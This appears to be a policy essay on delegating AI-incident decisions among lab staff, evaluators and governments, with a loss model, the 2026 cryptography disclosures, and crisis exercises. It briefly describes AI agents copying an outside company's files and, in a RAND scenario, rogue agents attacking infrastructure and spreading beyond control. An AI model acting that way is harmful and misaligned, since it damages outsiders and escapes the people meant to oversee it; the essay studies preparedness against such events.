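A much simpler model can combine these ideas. Suppose that every incident has a best response somewhere on a scale, and that the loss from any other response is the square of its distance from the best one. Missing by 2 is then four times as bad as missing by 1. The superior should delegate when:

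bias² + extra error + mismatch < delay

- **Bias** is how far the subordinate's own aims pull the response away from what the superior wants. It stands for trust.
- **Extra error** is how much worse the subordinate's misjudgements are than the superior's, on average. It stands for competence.
- **Mismatch** is the cost of decisions that do not fit with what other people are doing. It stands for shared understanding.
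- **Delay** is the error added because the situation changes before an answer comes back.

Only bias needs squaring, because the other three are already squared errors or costs on the same scale.

Suppose the bias is 0.2 (0.04 when squared), the extra error is 0.02 and the mismatch is 0.03. The loss from delegating is then 0.09. If each hour of delay adds a loss of 0.01 and an answer takes 6 hours, the loss from waiting is 0.06, so the subordinate should refer the decision upwards. If an answer takes 12 hours, the loss from waiting is 0.12, so the superior should delegate. The two losses are equal at 9 hours. Nobody has measured the real values for a lab or a government.

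| Situation | Bias² | Extra error | Mismatch | Total | Delegate if an answer takes more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 9 hours |
| Twice the bias | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 21 hours |
| Four times the mismatch | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 18 hours |
| Superior judges worse than the subordinate | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 5 hours |

In this model, none of the three conditions is strictly necessary. A weakness in one increases the loss from delegating, but strength in another or a long enough delay can make up for it. Serious distrust adds an especially large loss because the model squares the bias, which is the difference in aims. Small differences hardly matter, since a bias of 0.05 would add only 0.0025.

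The loss from each hour of waiting also varies between incidents. In the 2 a.m. case a superior is one hour away. If the loss is 0.01 an hour, the duty manager should always ring first. But if the agent is copying the outside company's files, the loss from an hour's wait might be 0.10, which is more than the 0.09 loss from delegating.

The downsides of delegating also vary between decisions. Stopping one agent hardly affects anyone else's plans, so the mismatch is close to zero, but stopping every agent affects hospitals that have made no preparations, so the mismatch is much larger.

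### What the model leaves out

The model compares average losses, which can hide a small chance of disaster. Suppose that letting the manager decide on a full shutdown adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a loss of 100. That adds 0.10 to the expected loss from delegating, for a total of 0.19, and the manager should refer the decision even if an answer takes 12 hours. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the total is 0.10 and delegating is still better. Nobody could tell those two probabilities apart for a kind of crisis that has never happened. Waiting can also allow permanent harm, in which case the extra expected loss should be added to that of waiting.

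Superiors often don't know how biased a subordinate is. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The average is still 0.2, but the average of the squares is 0.08, twice the original figure. The expected loss from delegating is now 0.13, so the superior should keep a decision that takes 12 hours to answer. Not knowing whether to trust someone therefore increases the expected loss from delegating, even if that person turns out to be completely reliable. An official who has never dealt with a lab faces this uncertainty.

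The model also measures bias against the superior's aims, so a manager who protects the outside company counts as biased if the executive cares more about revenue. It also treats the conditions as separate, although someone who misunderstands the situation will usually judge it badly too.

### Objections to waiting for the conditions

One objection is that trust grows through delegation, so a superior who waits for trust first may never delegate. The Army's own account is close to circular. Subordinates use their initiative when they believe that the commander trusts them, and commanders trust subordinates who have shown good judgement, so one of them has to act before trust is established.

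Delegating can be worth a small loss for this reason. In the original example, delegating a decision that would take 6 hours to answer leads to a loss 0.03 greater than referring it. If the subordinate learns from the experience what the superior wants, and the bias halves to 0.1, the loss from delegating later decisions falls from 0.09 to 0.06. The superior recovers the extra 0.03 the next time a decision would take 9 hours or more to answer. Another 6-hour decision would recover none of it, because delegating and referring would now lead to the same loss. The chance to learn is a good reason for a lab's executives to delegate minor decisions in ordinary weeks, but a poor reason to give a stranger a grave decision during a crisis, when the lesson may come too late to use.

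A second objection is that doctrine requires subordinates to be competent enough, when they should be compared with whoever would decide instead. An executive who wakes at 3 a.m. and has not seen the logs may judge worse than the duty manager. The extra error from delegating is then negative, and delegation makes sense after a much shorter delay. This is the strongest objection to the claim that all three conditions are necessary, because even a mediocre subordinate can be the best person available. It does not settle who has the right to decide, since a minister can accept a risk on the public's behalf and even a very able engineer cannot.

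The third objection is that labs will act even if the conditions are not met, because they control the agent. A government that doubts a lab's judgement cannot take over its decision at 2 a.m., and the lab is still making a decision if it leaves the agent running. This is true for the first few minutes. The government's practical choice is whether to help the lab decide well, for instance by telling it in advance which services most need protection.

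But the objection applies only to what a lab can do to its own systems. The lab's executives still have to decide how much to leave to the duty manager, and the lab still has no power over a hospital's network. Labs can also hand over a decision voluntarily, as three reportedly did in the autumn of 2026 when the US government asked them to pause some research.

### When central control is better

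The case for central control is strongest where a mistake is permanent or mainly harms other people. A lab can restart an agent it stopped by mistake, but it can't withdraw a method of breaking codes once the method is public. When a decision is permanent and the situation isn't changing quickly, rushing has little benefit and could do a lot of harm.

Even honest people are biased when the harm falls on outsiders, as Anthropic's choice of the more usable version of Mythos 5 suggests. Someone who answers to both a lab's customers and the people its agents might harm is better placed to weigh the two groups' interests.

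The risk of a mistake also depends on how many people can act independently, a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. Suppose five labs each know about a dangerous method, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If the government alone made the decision and was exactly as careful as each lab, the chance would be 10 percent.

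The calculation applies only where one lab's action affects everyone. If five labs decide separately whether to stop their own agents, one lab's mistake does not bind the others, whereas a single authority's mistake would bind all five. Central control therefore suits decisions about publishing dangerous knowledge much better than decisions about stopping a particular agent.

### Substitutes for a missing condition

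If a condition is missing and there is no time to ask, people can sometimes reduce the need for it by limiting the range of decisions a person may make, as in Holmström's work. Someone who may only stop single agents cannot do much damage, however biased or inexperienced, so narrow authority partly replaces both trust and competence. However, nobody can list the right options for an event that nobody foresaw, and a manager whose list is too narrow will still have to call someone.

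Taking reversible steps first reduces the need for shared understanding. The duty manager could suspend the agent and keep its memory and logs, so that an executive can restart it in the morning. The manager can then act before the other parties agree on what the agent was doing. But a step that the lab can reverse can still have effects on others that it can't reverse, such as a missed dose of medicine while the service is suspended.

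Agreed triggers go further because they let people settle the argument before a crisis. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a public registry for such triggers. An independent panel would choose scenarios, and labs, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan for them, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans and look for gaps and overlaps.

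Comparing plans matters because plans that are sensible separately can clash. Suppose a lab plans to cut off all its customers if its model misbehaves, and fifty hospitals each plan to switch to the same rival model. The rival may not have enough computers to serve all fifty at once, and no hospital could discover this from its own plan.

Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to prevent a collective disaster. When they did not know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. A published trigger would remove some of that uncertainty. If every lab has promised to stop an agent and call the victim once the lab confirms an intrusion from its own logs, no lab has to guess what the others will do.

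The registry does not exist, and labs have reasons to resist it. As Mengesha points out, fixed triggers reduce the freedom that companies value when they bargain with regulators and competitors. A trigger that goes off too easily also loses credibility. To encourage companies to keep their word, the proposal includes bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act when their trigger was met. That might work for a clear event such as a confirmed intrusion, but it would work badly for an ambiguous one, because a company could deny that its trigger had been met. Triggers, like narrow authority, also help little with events that nobody foresaw.

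Requiring a second person's consent is mainly a substitute for trusting one individual. The US military, for example, never leaves one person alone with a nuclear weapon. Suppose that two engineers would each approve an unjustified shutdown 10 percent of the time. If they judge independently, both will approve it only 1 percent of the time. But if each would also refuse a justified shutdown 10 percent of the time, at least one of them will block it 19 percent of the time. That refusal rate is reasonable when the rule protects against shutting down the whole service by mistake, but too high when the decision is whether to stop a single agent.

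If the second person is another engineer at the lab, they could answer within minutes, but they have the same employer as the first and may rely on the same AI adviser, so both may make the same mistake. An evaluator at a safety institute would be more independent but harder to reach.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In the second half of 2026, researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The decision whether to publish the details had both features that favour central control, because publication would be permanent and the harm would fall on almost everyone who uses a computer.

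Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and had consulted closely with the government on what to disclose and when (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods they used and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

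VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISSI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause this work.

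VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had agreed. A Reuters report published the next day, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that all three had paused at the NSA's request. One of them said that Anthropic had been holding off since October, and Google's work came to a near standstill in November. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

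#### Competence

The NSA is unusually well qualified to judge these findings. It makes and breaks codes, and VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to handle an encryption crisis. The objection that the centre may know less than the people on the spot is therefore weak here. The labs know their own models better, but judging who could exploit a weakness, and how soon, depends partly on intelligence that only the government has.

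#### Trust

The labs trusted the government enough to tell it about the weaknesses and to let it influence what they published. Anthropic did so even though it was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Self-interest may partly explain the labs' cooperation, because a lab that published such a finding alone would take the blame for any harm.

The government's trust in the labs looks more limited. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, which is a doubt about the labs' security, not their honesty. The NSA is also considering rules that would require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let the agency see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

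Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that much of the field regards the NSA as a malicious actor. The NSA reads foreign messages and can benefit from a weakness that stays secret, so its aims may differ from those of a bank that needs to fix that weakness. The agency did tell people to replace vulnerable systems, which counts against the worst suspicions, but outsiders cannot check whether it has told them everything they need to know.

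#### Shared understanding

The labs and the NSA seem to agree that the weaknesses are real, but they agree less about what to do next. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In a podcast released the next day, Sam Altman said the government was right to decide how such research is done and "who sees what when". These positions are compatible because a company can think a decision is mistaken and still accept the government's right to make it.

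Everybody else had much less information. The NSA first warned the public on 2 December. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that it told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, codes designed to withstand future quantum computers. In a joint statement the same day, ONCD (the White House's cybersecurity office), NSA and CISA described the discoveries as no "immediate and widespread threat". But in its own announcement, the NSA called them a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026).

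These messages do not strictly contradict each other. A weakness can be serious in the long run without being dangerous this week, and spies can store encrypted messages now to read later. But few readers had enough information to reconcile them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had also published research on a possible attack against lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the new post-quantum codes. The NSA was not referring to that research, but at first nobody outside could tell.

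The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the labs and the government coordinated their statements on 5 December. The government and the labs had been talking for months, so they could have prepared one clear explanation before the first warning. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued that warning sooner than even the companies expected.

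Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that on 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. He said that it affected algorithms in current use and was unrelated to Anthropic's lattice research. His confirmation was useful as a second opinion, but it is hard to know how independent it was, because the British had learned of the discovery from their American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about who had made it to the NSA.

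The timetables also differ. Anthropic and OpenAI, who know the weaknesses best, are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, while Britain has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The labs may be able to move faster, may be more likely targets, or may think the danger is closer than British officials do. Outsiders, such as a bank that has to choose between the two dates, cannot tell which explanation is right.

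Even so, people can act on the official advice without knowing the secret. According to the joint statement, the findings do not affect the new American post-quantum standards, so moving to them makes sense whichever older algorithm is weak. The NSA also suggested larger versions of established codes as a stopgap for systems that cannot move yet. Like the order to land every aircraft, this advice requires little shared understanding from the people who follow it.

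#### Whether the labs were right to defer

The labs were right to consult the government before publishing. The weaknesses had always existed and posed no immediate threat, so waiting a few weeks did little harm, while publishing the methods too early could have done permanent harm. A similar delay would not be justified in the 2 a.m. case, because the harm there grows by the hour and the victim needs the warning to stop it.

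The case for pausing the research is weaker, because the delay has larger drawbacks. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and Chinese researchers kept working, the pause would have used up about two thirds of the lead. The lead in cryptography may differ from the overall lead. A pause also stops American labs from finding further weaknesses that defenders would want to know about.

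Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." This is persuasive about the long run, but a pause could still give defenders a few months to replace old codes, and it lowers the risk that someone steals a finished attack from a lab. The value of a pause depends on how close foreign researchers are to the same results, which the public does not know.

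The public also does not know which algorithms are affected, how much weaker they are than people believed, or how long the pause will last. Soghoian understands that the experts who know have promised secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, issued one short statement that named no algorithms. Central control has kept a dangerous method out of circulation, but it has also prevented most of the people qualified to check the government's judgement from doing so.

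## Whether the conditions can be built before a crisis

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline. The government was worried about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that Anthropic described as narrow. The two sides reached an agreement, and Anthropic restored access on 30 June. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) calls the episode a "pickup game" because government and industry made up the rules as they went along and had no agreed set of facts.

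That dispute lasted 18 days, which left time to improvise. The three people in the 2 a.m. case would have to rely on whatever competence, trust and shared understanding they already had. Several writers, including Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, think labs and governments can build more of all three beforehand.

### What each kind of preparation is for

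Joint exercises mainly build competence and trust. People practise decisions that seldom come up in ordinary work, and they see how their counterparts behave when information is scarce. An evaluator who has watched a duty manager admit to not knowing something in three exercises has some reason to believe the manager during a real incident, but only some, because admitting this in an exercise has no consequences.

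Staff exchanges build trust and understanding. An evaluator who spends six months at a lab learns which logs exist and who can read them. Security clearances give people access to secret government information, so an official can tell a cleared engineer why an alert matters. But a clearance doesn't show that someone has good judgement, only that the government trusts them to keep secrets.

Common terms and contact lists build shared understanding and require few resources, but people still have to agree on the terms. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese guidelines that sort AI security incidents into four levels of severity, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels, starting at 0 for normal operation. Contact lists also need to be tested, preferably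 at night. With one test message, OpenAI would have learned that nobody read Services Australia's public inbox until the next day.

Honest reviews after incidents can help with all three conditions. They give people feedback on their decisions, produce one account of events that everyone can use, and show whether organisations punish people who admit mistakes. The EU's code of practice encourages candour by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

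### Whether exercises improve later performance

Some of the best evidence comes from maternity wards, where the same emergencies recur often enough for researchers to count the results. In 2008 Tim Draycott and colleagues reported on a Bristol hospital that had trained its maternity staff to deal with shoulder dystocia, in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. The share of these babies who were injured fell from 9.3 percent (30 of 324) before the training to 2.3 percent (6 of 262) afterwards. The study had no comparison hospital, so other improvements may explain part of the change. A 2020 trial, which introduced similar emergency training to 12 Scottish maternity units in random order, found no clear reduction in the number of babies born in poor condition. That measure is much broader than the Bristol study's, so it could have hidden a benefit in particular emergencies.

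Debriefs after practice also have measured benefits. In 2013, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples covering 2,136 people and found that those who held a debrief performed about 25 percent better on average than those who did not. But many of the studies used simulations or training tasks, in which the next attempt closely resembles the last.

Research on large emergency exercises relies heavily on participants' own reports. In 2017, Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed 64 studies of health emergency exercises and found that participants often reported more knowledge and confidence afterwards. Her team later surveyed hospital staff who had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing. Staff who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared, but this may be because conscientious staff are more likely both to volunteer for exercises and to prepare in other ways.

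People's confidence in their own ability is also a poor substitute for measuring it. A 2006 review by David Davis and colleagues found 20 comparisons between doctors' ratings of their own ability and an outside assessment. Thirteen of these showed little or no relationship between the two, or an inverse one.

Even a realistic exercise achieves little if nobody acts on it. In July 2004 about 300 officials worked through "Hurricane Pam", an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans. They had not finished the resulting plans when Katrina arrived 13 months later.

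The maternity studies suggest that drills would help most with stopping an AI agent, saving its logs and phoning the victim, because these tasks have a known method and quick feedback. There is much less reason to expect a yearly discussion to teach anyone when to cut off every customer.

### What the labs have rehearsed

Some labs are preparing for a catastrophe, but the fullest public account describes very little practice at stopping one. In October, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

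The executives were mainly concerned about a public and political revolt. According to Curi, the planning includes testing worst-case scenarios but focuses on educating members of Congress. The companies want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a crisis. Curi's account does not mention anyone practising how to shut down an agent, warn a victim or send logs to an evaluator, so these rehearsals appear to be mainly about policy and communications.

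An OpenAI spokesperson gave a broader description, saying that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which could include containment. Anthropic declined to comment. Both companies may also run security drills that they do not discuss with reporters. The federal guidance of October 2026 recommends that labs hold such drills.

Planning how a lab will approach legislators in a crisis has some value, because legislators who already understand the technology are less likely to pass a bad law in a panic. But it does nothing for the duty manager's competence, and it could weaken trust, since an official who reads that a lab has rehearsed its approach to Congress would be right to ask for evidence that it has also rehearsed a shutdown.

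### Exercises with more than one kind of organisation

The clearest case of labs and officials practising together dates from 2024. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two exercises led by a branch of the cybersecurity agency CISA. The first, in June, included the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, along with Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand sent observers. According to CISA's announcement, the June exercise lasted four hours and simulated a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system.

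The two exercises led to a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies can voluntarily share information with CISA. The guide was useful for shared understanding, but it does not show that the participants would handle an incident better, and many of them may have changed jobs since.

In 2025 RAND ran a harder scenario four times, with different participants. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

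The players wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan if China had attacked, but they wanted its help in locking down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. Doing both would be very hard. They also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. When they asked which infrastructure to unplug first, they had no detailed list and fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors.

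Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four sessions, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. Smith and colleagues do not list lab employees as a group of participants, although players said the government would probably need the labs' expertise. The sessions were meant to discover what people would want in such a crisis, and they did not test whether the players improved.

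*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later series of exercises, which RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila organised for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government financial backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost most of its leverage.

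The officials spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one. They could not check the model's risks independently, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. The officials found that specific advice to the most exposed organisations was more useful than broad warnings or silence, which is consistent with the confusion that followed the cryptography warnings in December.

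As far as the published accounts show, none of these exercises had a lab's staff, an institute's evaluators and government officials handle an incident together. They were also discussions, so participants could agree that the lab would call the institute without testing whether anyone would answer.

### Four proposals

The proposals below come from RAND, CNAS, Hersman and Chatham House, a London research institute. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments may accept strong international rules only after a crisis, and that they should prepare those rules now.

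| Proposal | Conditions it would mainly improve | Cost | Adoption by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues (RAND): a shared definition of loss of control, rehearsed escalation, incident reporting | Understanding and competence | Mostly staff time, plus research on containment | Partial: several reporting rules exist, and US agencies recommend drills |
| CNAS: a larger CAISSI, regular joint exercises, an incident review board | All three | $59.2 million a year for CAISSI alone | CAISSI receives about $10 million |
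| Wilkinson and colleagues (Chatham House): draft agreements, back-channels, crisis powers for safety institutes | Understanding and trust between governments | Years of negotiation and bigger budgets for institutes | Partial: the US and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents |
| Hersman: a centre where labs and intelligence agencies share secret information | Understanding and trust | Secure premises, classified computers and cleared staff, with no total given | Still a proposal in July |

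These partial matches do not show that governments were following the proposals. California, for example, passed its reporting law for its own reasons.

RAND's proposal would most help the duty manager, who would know whom to call and would have practised doing it. But nobody yet knows what a good plan looks like. Gruetzemacher describes managing loss-of-control incidents as a new field, with most of the directly relevant work less than a year old and no general agreement on what counts as loss of control. If the plan is bad, rehearsing it will make staff better at carrying it out, so drills should include some incidents that the plan does not fit.

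CNAS proposed giving the American institute 100 employees at about $342,000 each, $5 million for computing, and $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel. Ten of the employees would deal with companies and other agencies, just about enough to staff two posts at all hours. The institute's actual budget is about a sixth of what CNAS proposed. The Super Intelligence Force has some of the coordinating role that CNAS wanted for a White House working group, but with different leaders.

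CNAS's proposed review board draws on the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members came from federal agencies and companies such as Google and Microsoft. After Chinese hackers got into government email accounts through Microsoft's systems in 2023, Microsoft published an incorrect explanation. The board investigated and reported in April 2024 that the company's security culture was inadequate. But the board completed only three major investigations, because its members worked part-time and it could not compel companies to give evidence. The Trump administration dismissed the members in early 2025. CNAS wants the new board to have full-time members and the power to demand documents, and wants cooperating companies to have some protection from liability.

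Chatham House's prepared agreements work on a slower timescale. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a 2016 treaty amendment to reduce the use of hydrofluorocarbons, gases that warm the climate. American officials had a draft ready years earlier, which sped up the final agreement. A draft treaty would help in the weeks after an AI disaster, but not an official responding at 4 a.m. The paper's back-channels and its proposed cross-border teams of technical experts could help that official if their members had already worked together. The argument rests on interviews and a few past crises, so it is better evidence of what has helped before than of what would work for AI.

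Hersman wants officials and lab employees to work side by side on threats too secret for ordinary channels, starting with biological weapons. Companies would supply information about suspicious users and dangerous capabilities, but not customers' identifiable records. Hersman also wants labs and officials to test the arrangement together in exercises, which would fill the gap left by earlier exercises. In October the Super Intelligence Force was still working out how labs should alert the government, so evidently much of the centre's role remained unsettled.

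### Turnover and outdated plans

Trust between two people disappears when one of them changes jobs. Suppose a quarter of trained staff leave each year, and one duty manager, one evaluator and one official have practised together. If they leave independently, the chance that all three are still in their posts a year later is 0.75³, or about 42 percent. If two people in each role had practised, the chance that every role still had at least one of them would be about 82 percent. CAISSI's changes of director show that turnover can be much faster at the top.

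Organisations can reduce this problem by training deputies and recording what they learned, but documents go out of date too. CNAS notes that the US government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and had not substantially revised it eight years later. AI models change much faster, so a lab could repeat a short drill before each major release to check the shutdown command and phone numbers, and save longer exercises for new kinds of incident.

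### Secrecy and competition law

Secrecy limits who can take part. Hersman expects clearances for lab staff to remain slow and available only to US citizens, which would exclude many AI researchers and possibly the duty manager. Officials could give such people a version of a warning with the secret parts removed, but preparing it would take time. Executive Order 14409 provides for "trusted partners" outside government. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* argues that there are no established criteria for properly assessing who qualifies.

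Other laws can also deter labs from sharing what they find. If a lab finds that its model can help design a weapon, export-control rules may make it a crime to send the details to someone not authorized to receive them. Hersman thinks changing some of these rules may require new legislation. Exercises can avoid the problem by using invented findings, but participants then learn less about the real ones.

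Competition law is a smaller obstacle to warnings than to joint action. Telling a rival that its agent is attacking somebody does not restrict what either company sells, but an agreement between two labs to suspend their services together might, so their lawyers would want to examine it before a crisis. American regulators said in 2014 that companies can share cybersecurity information without breaking antitrust law if they design the arrangement properly. Labs can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Wilkinson and colleagues want companies to agree on crisis protocols that override commercial rivalry, but concede that the current climate is very unfavourable.

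### Close ties and independent judgement

The contacts that build trust can also make people less willing to criticise each other. An evaluator seconded to a lab may hope for a much better-paid job there. An official who has spent two years building a relationship with a company may give its staff the benefit of the doubt when it isn't warranted. The European exercises revealed a similar problem for governments that had invested money and prestige in a developer.

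Close ties do not always have this effect. The Cyber Safety Review Board severely criticised Microsoft even though the Board included people from the industry. But it published its findings months after the event and had time to check them. An evaluator who has to decide during a crisis whether a friend's account is complete has less protection against wishful thinking.

Hersman would bar the government from using information from the centre to punish the companies that supplied it. American aviation has a similar arrangement. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA instead of to the regulator, which waives penalties for many accidental violations but not for crimes. This makes it safer to admit mistakes. But a very broad promise of this kind could let a reckless lab escape punishment by reporting its own misconduct first, so the aviation rule's exceptions are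 worth copying too.

An institute could also have one team of evaluators rehearse with a lab and another decide what to publish about it. Britain's institute could probably afford two such teams for each major lab, but CAISSI would struggle to staff one on its present budget.
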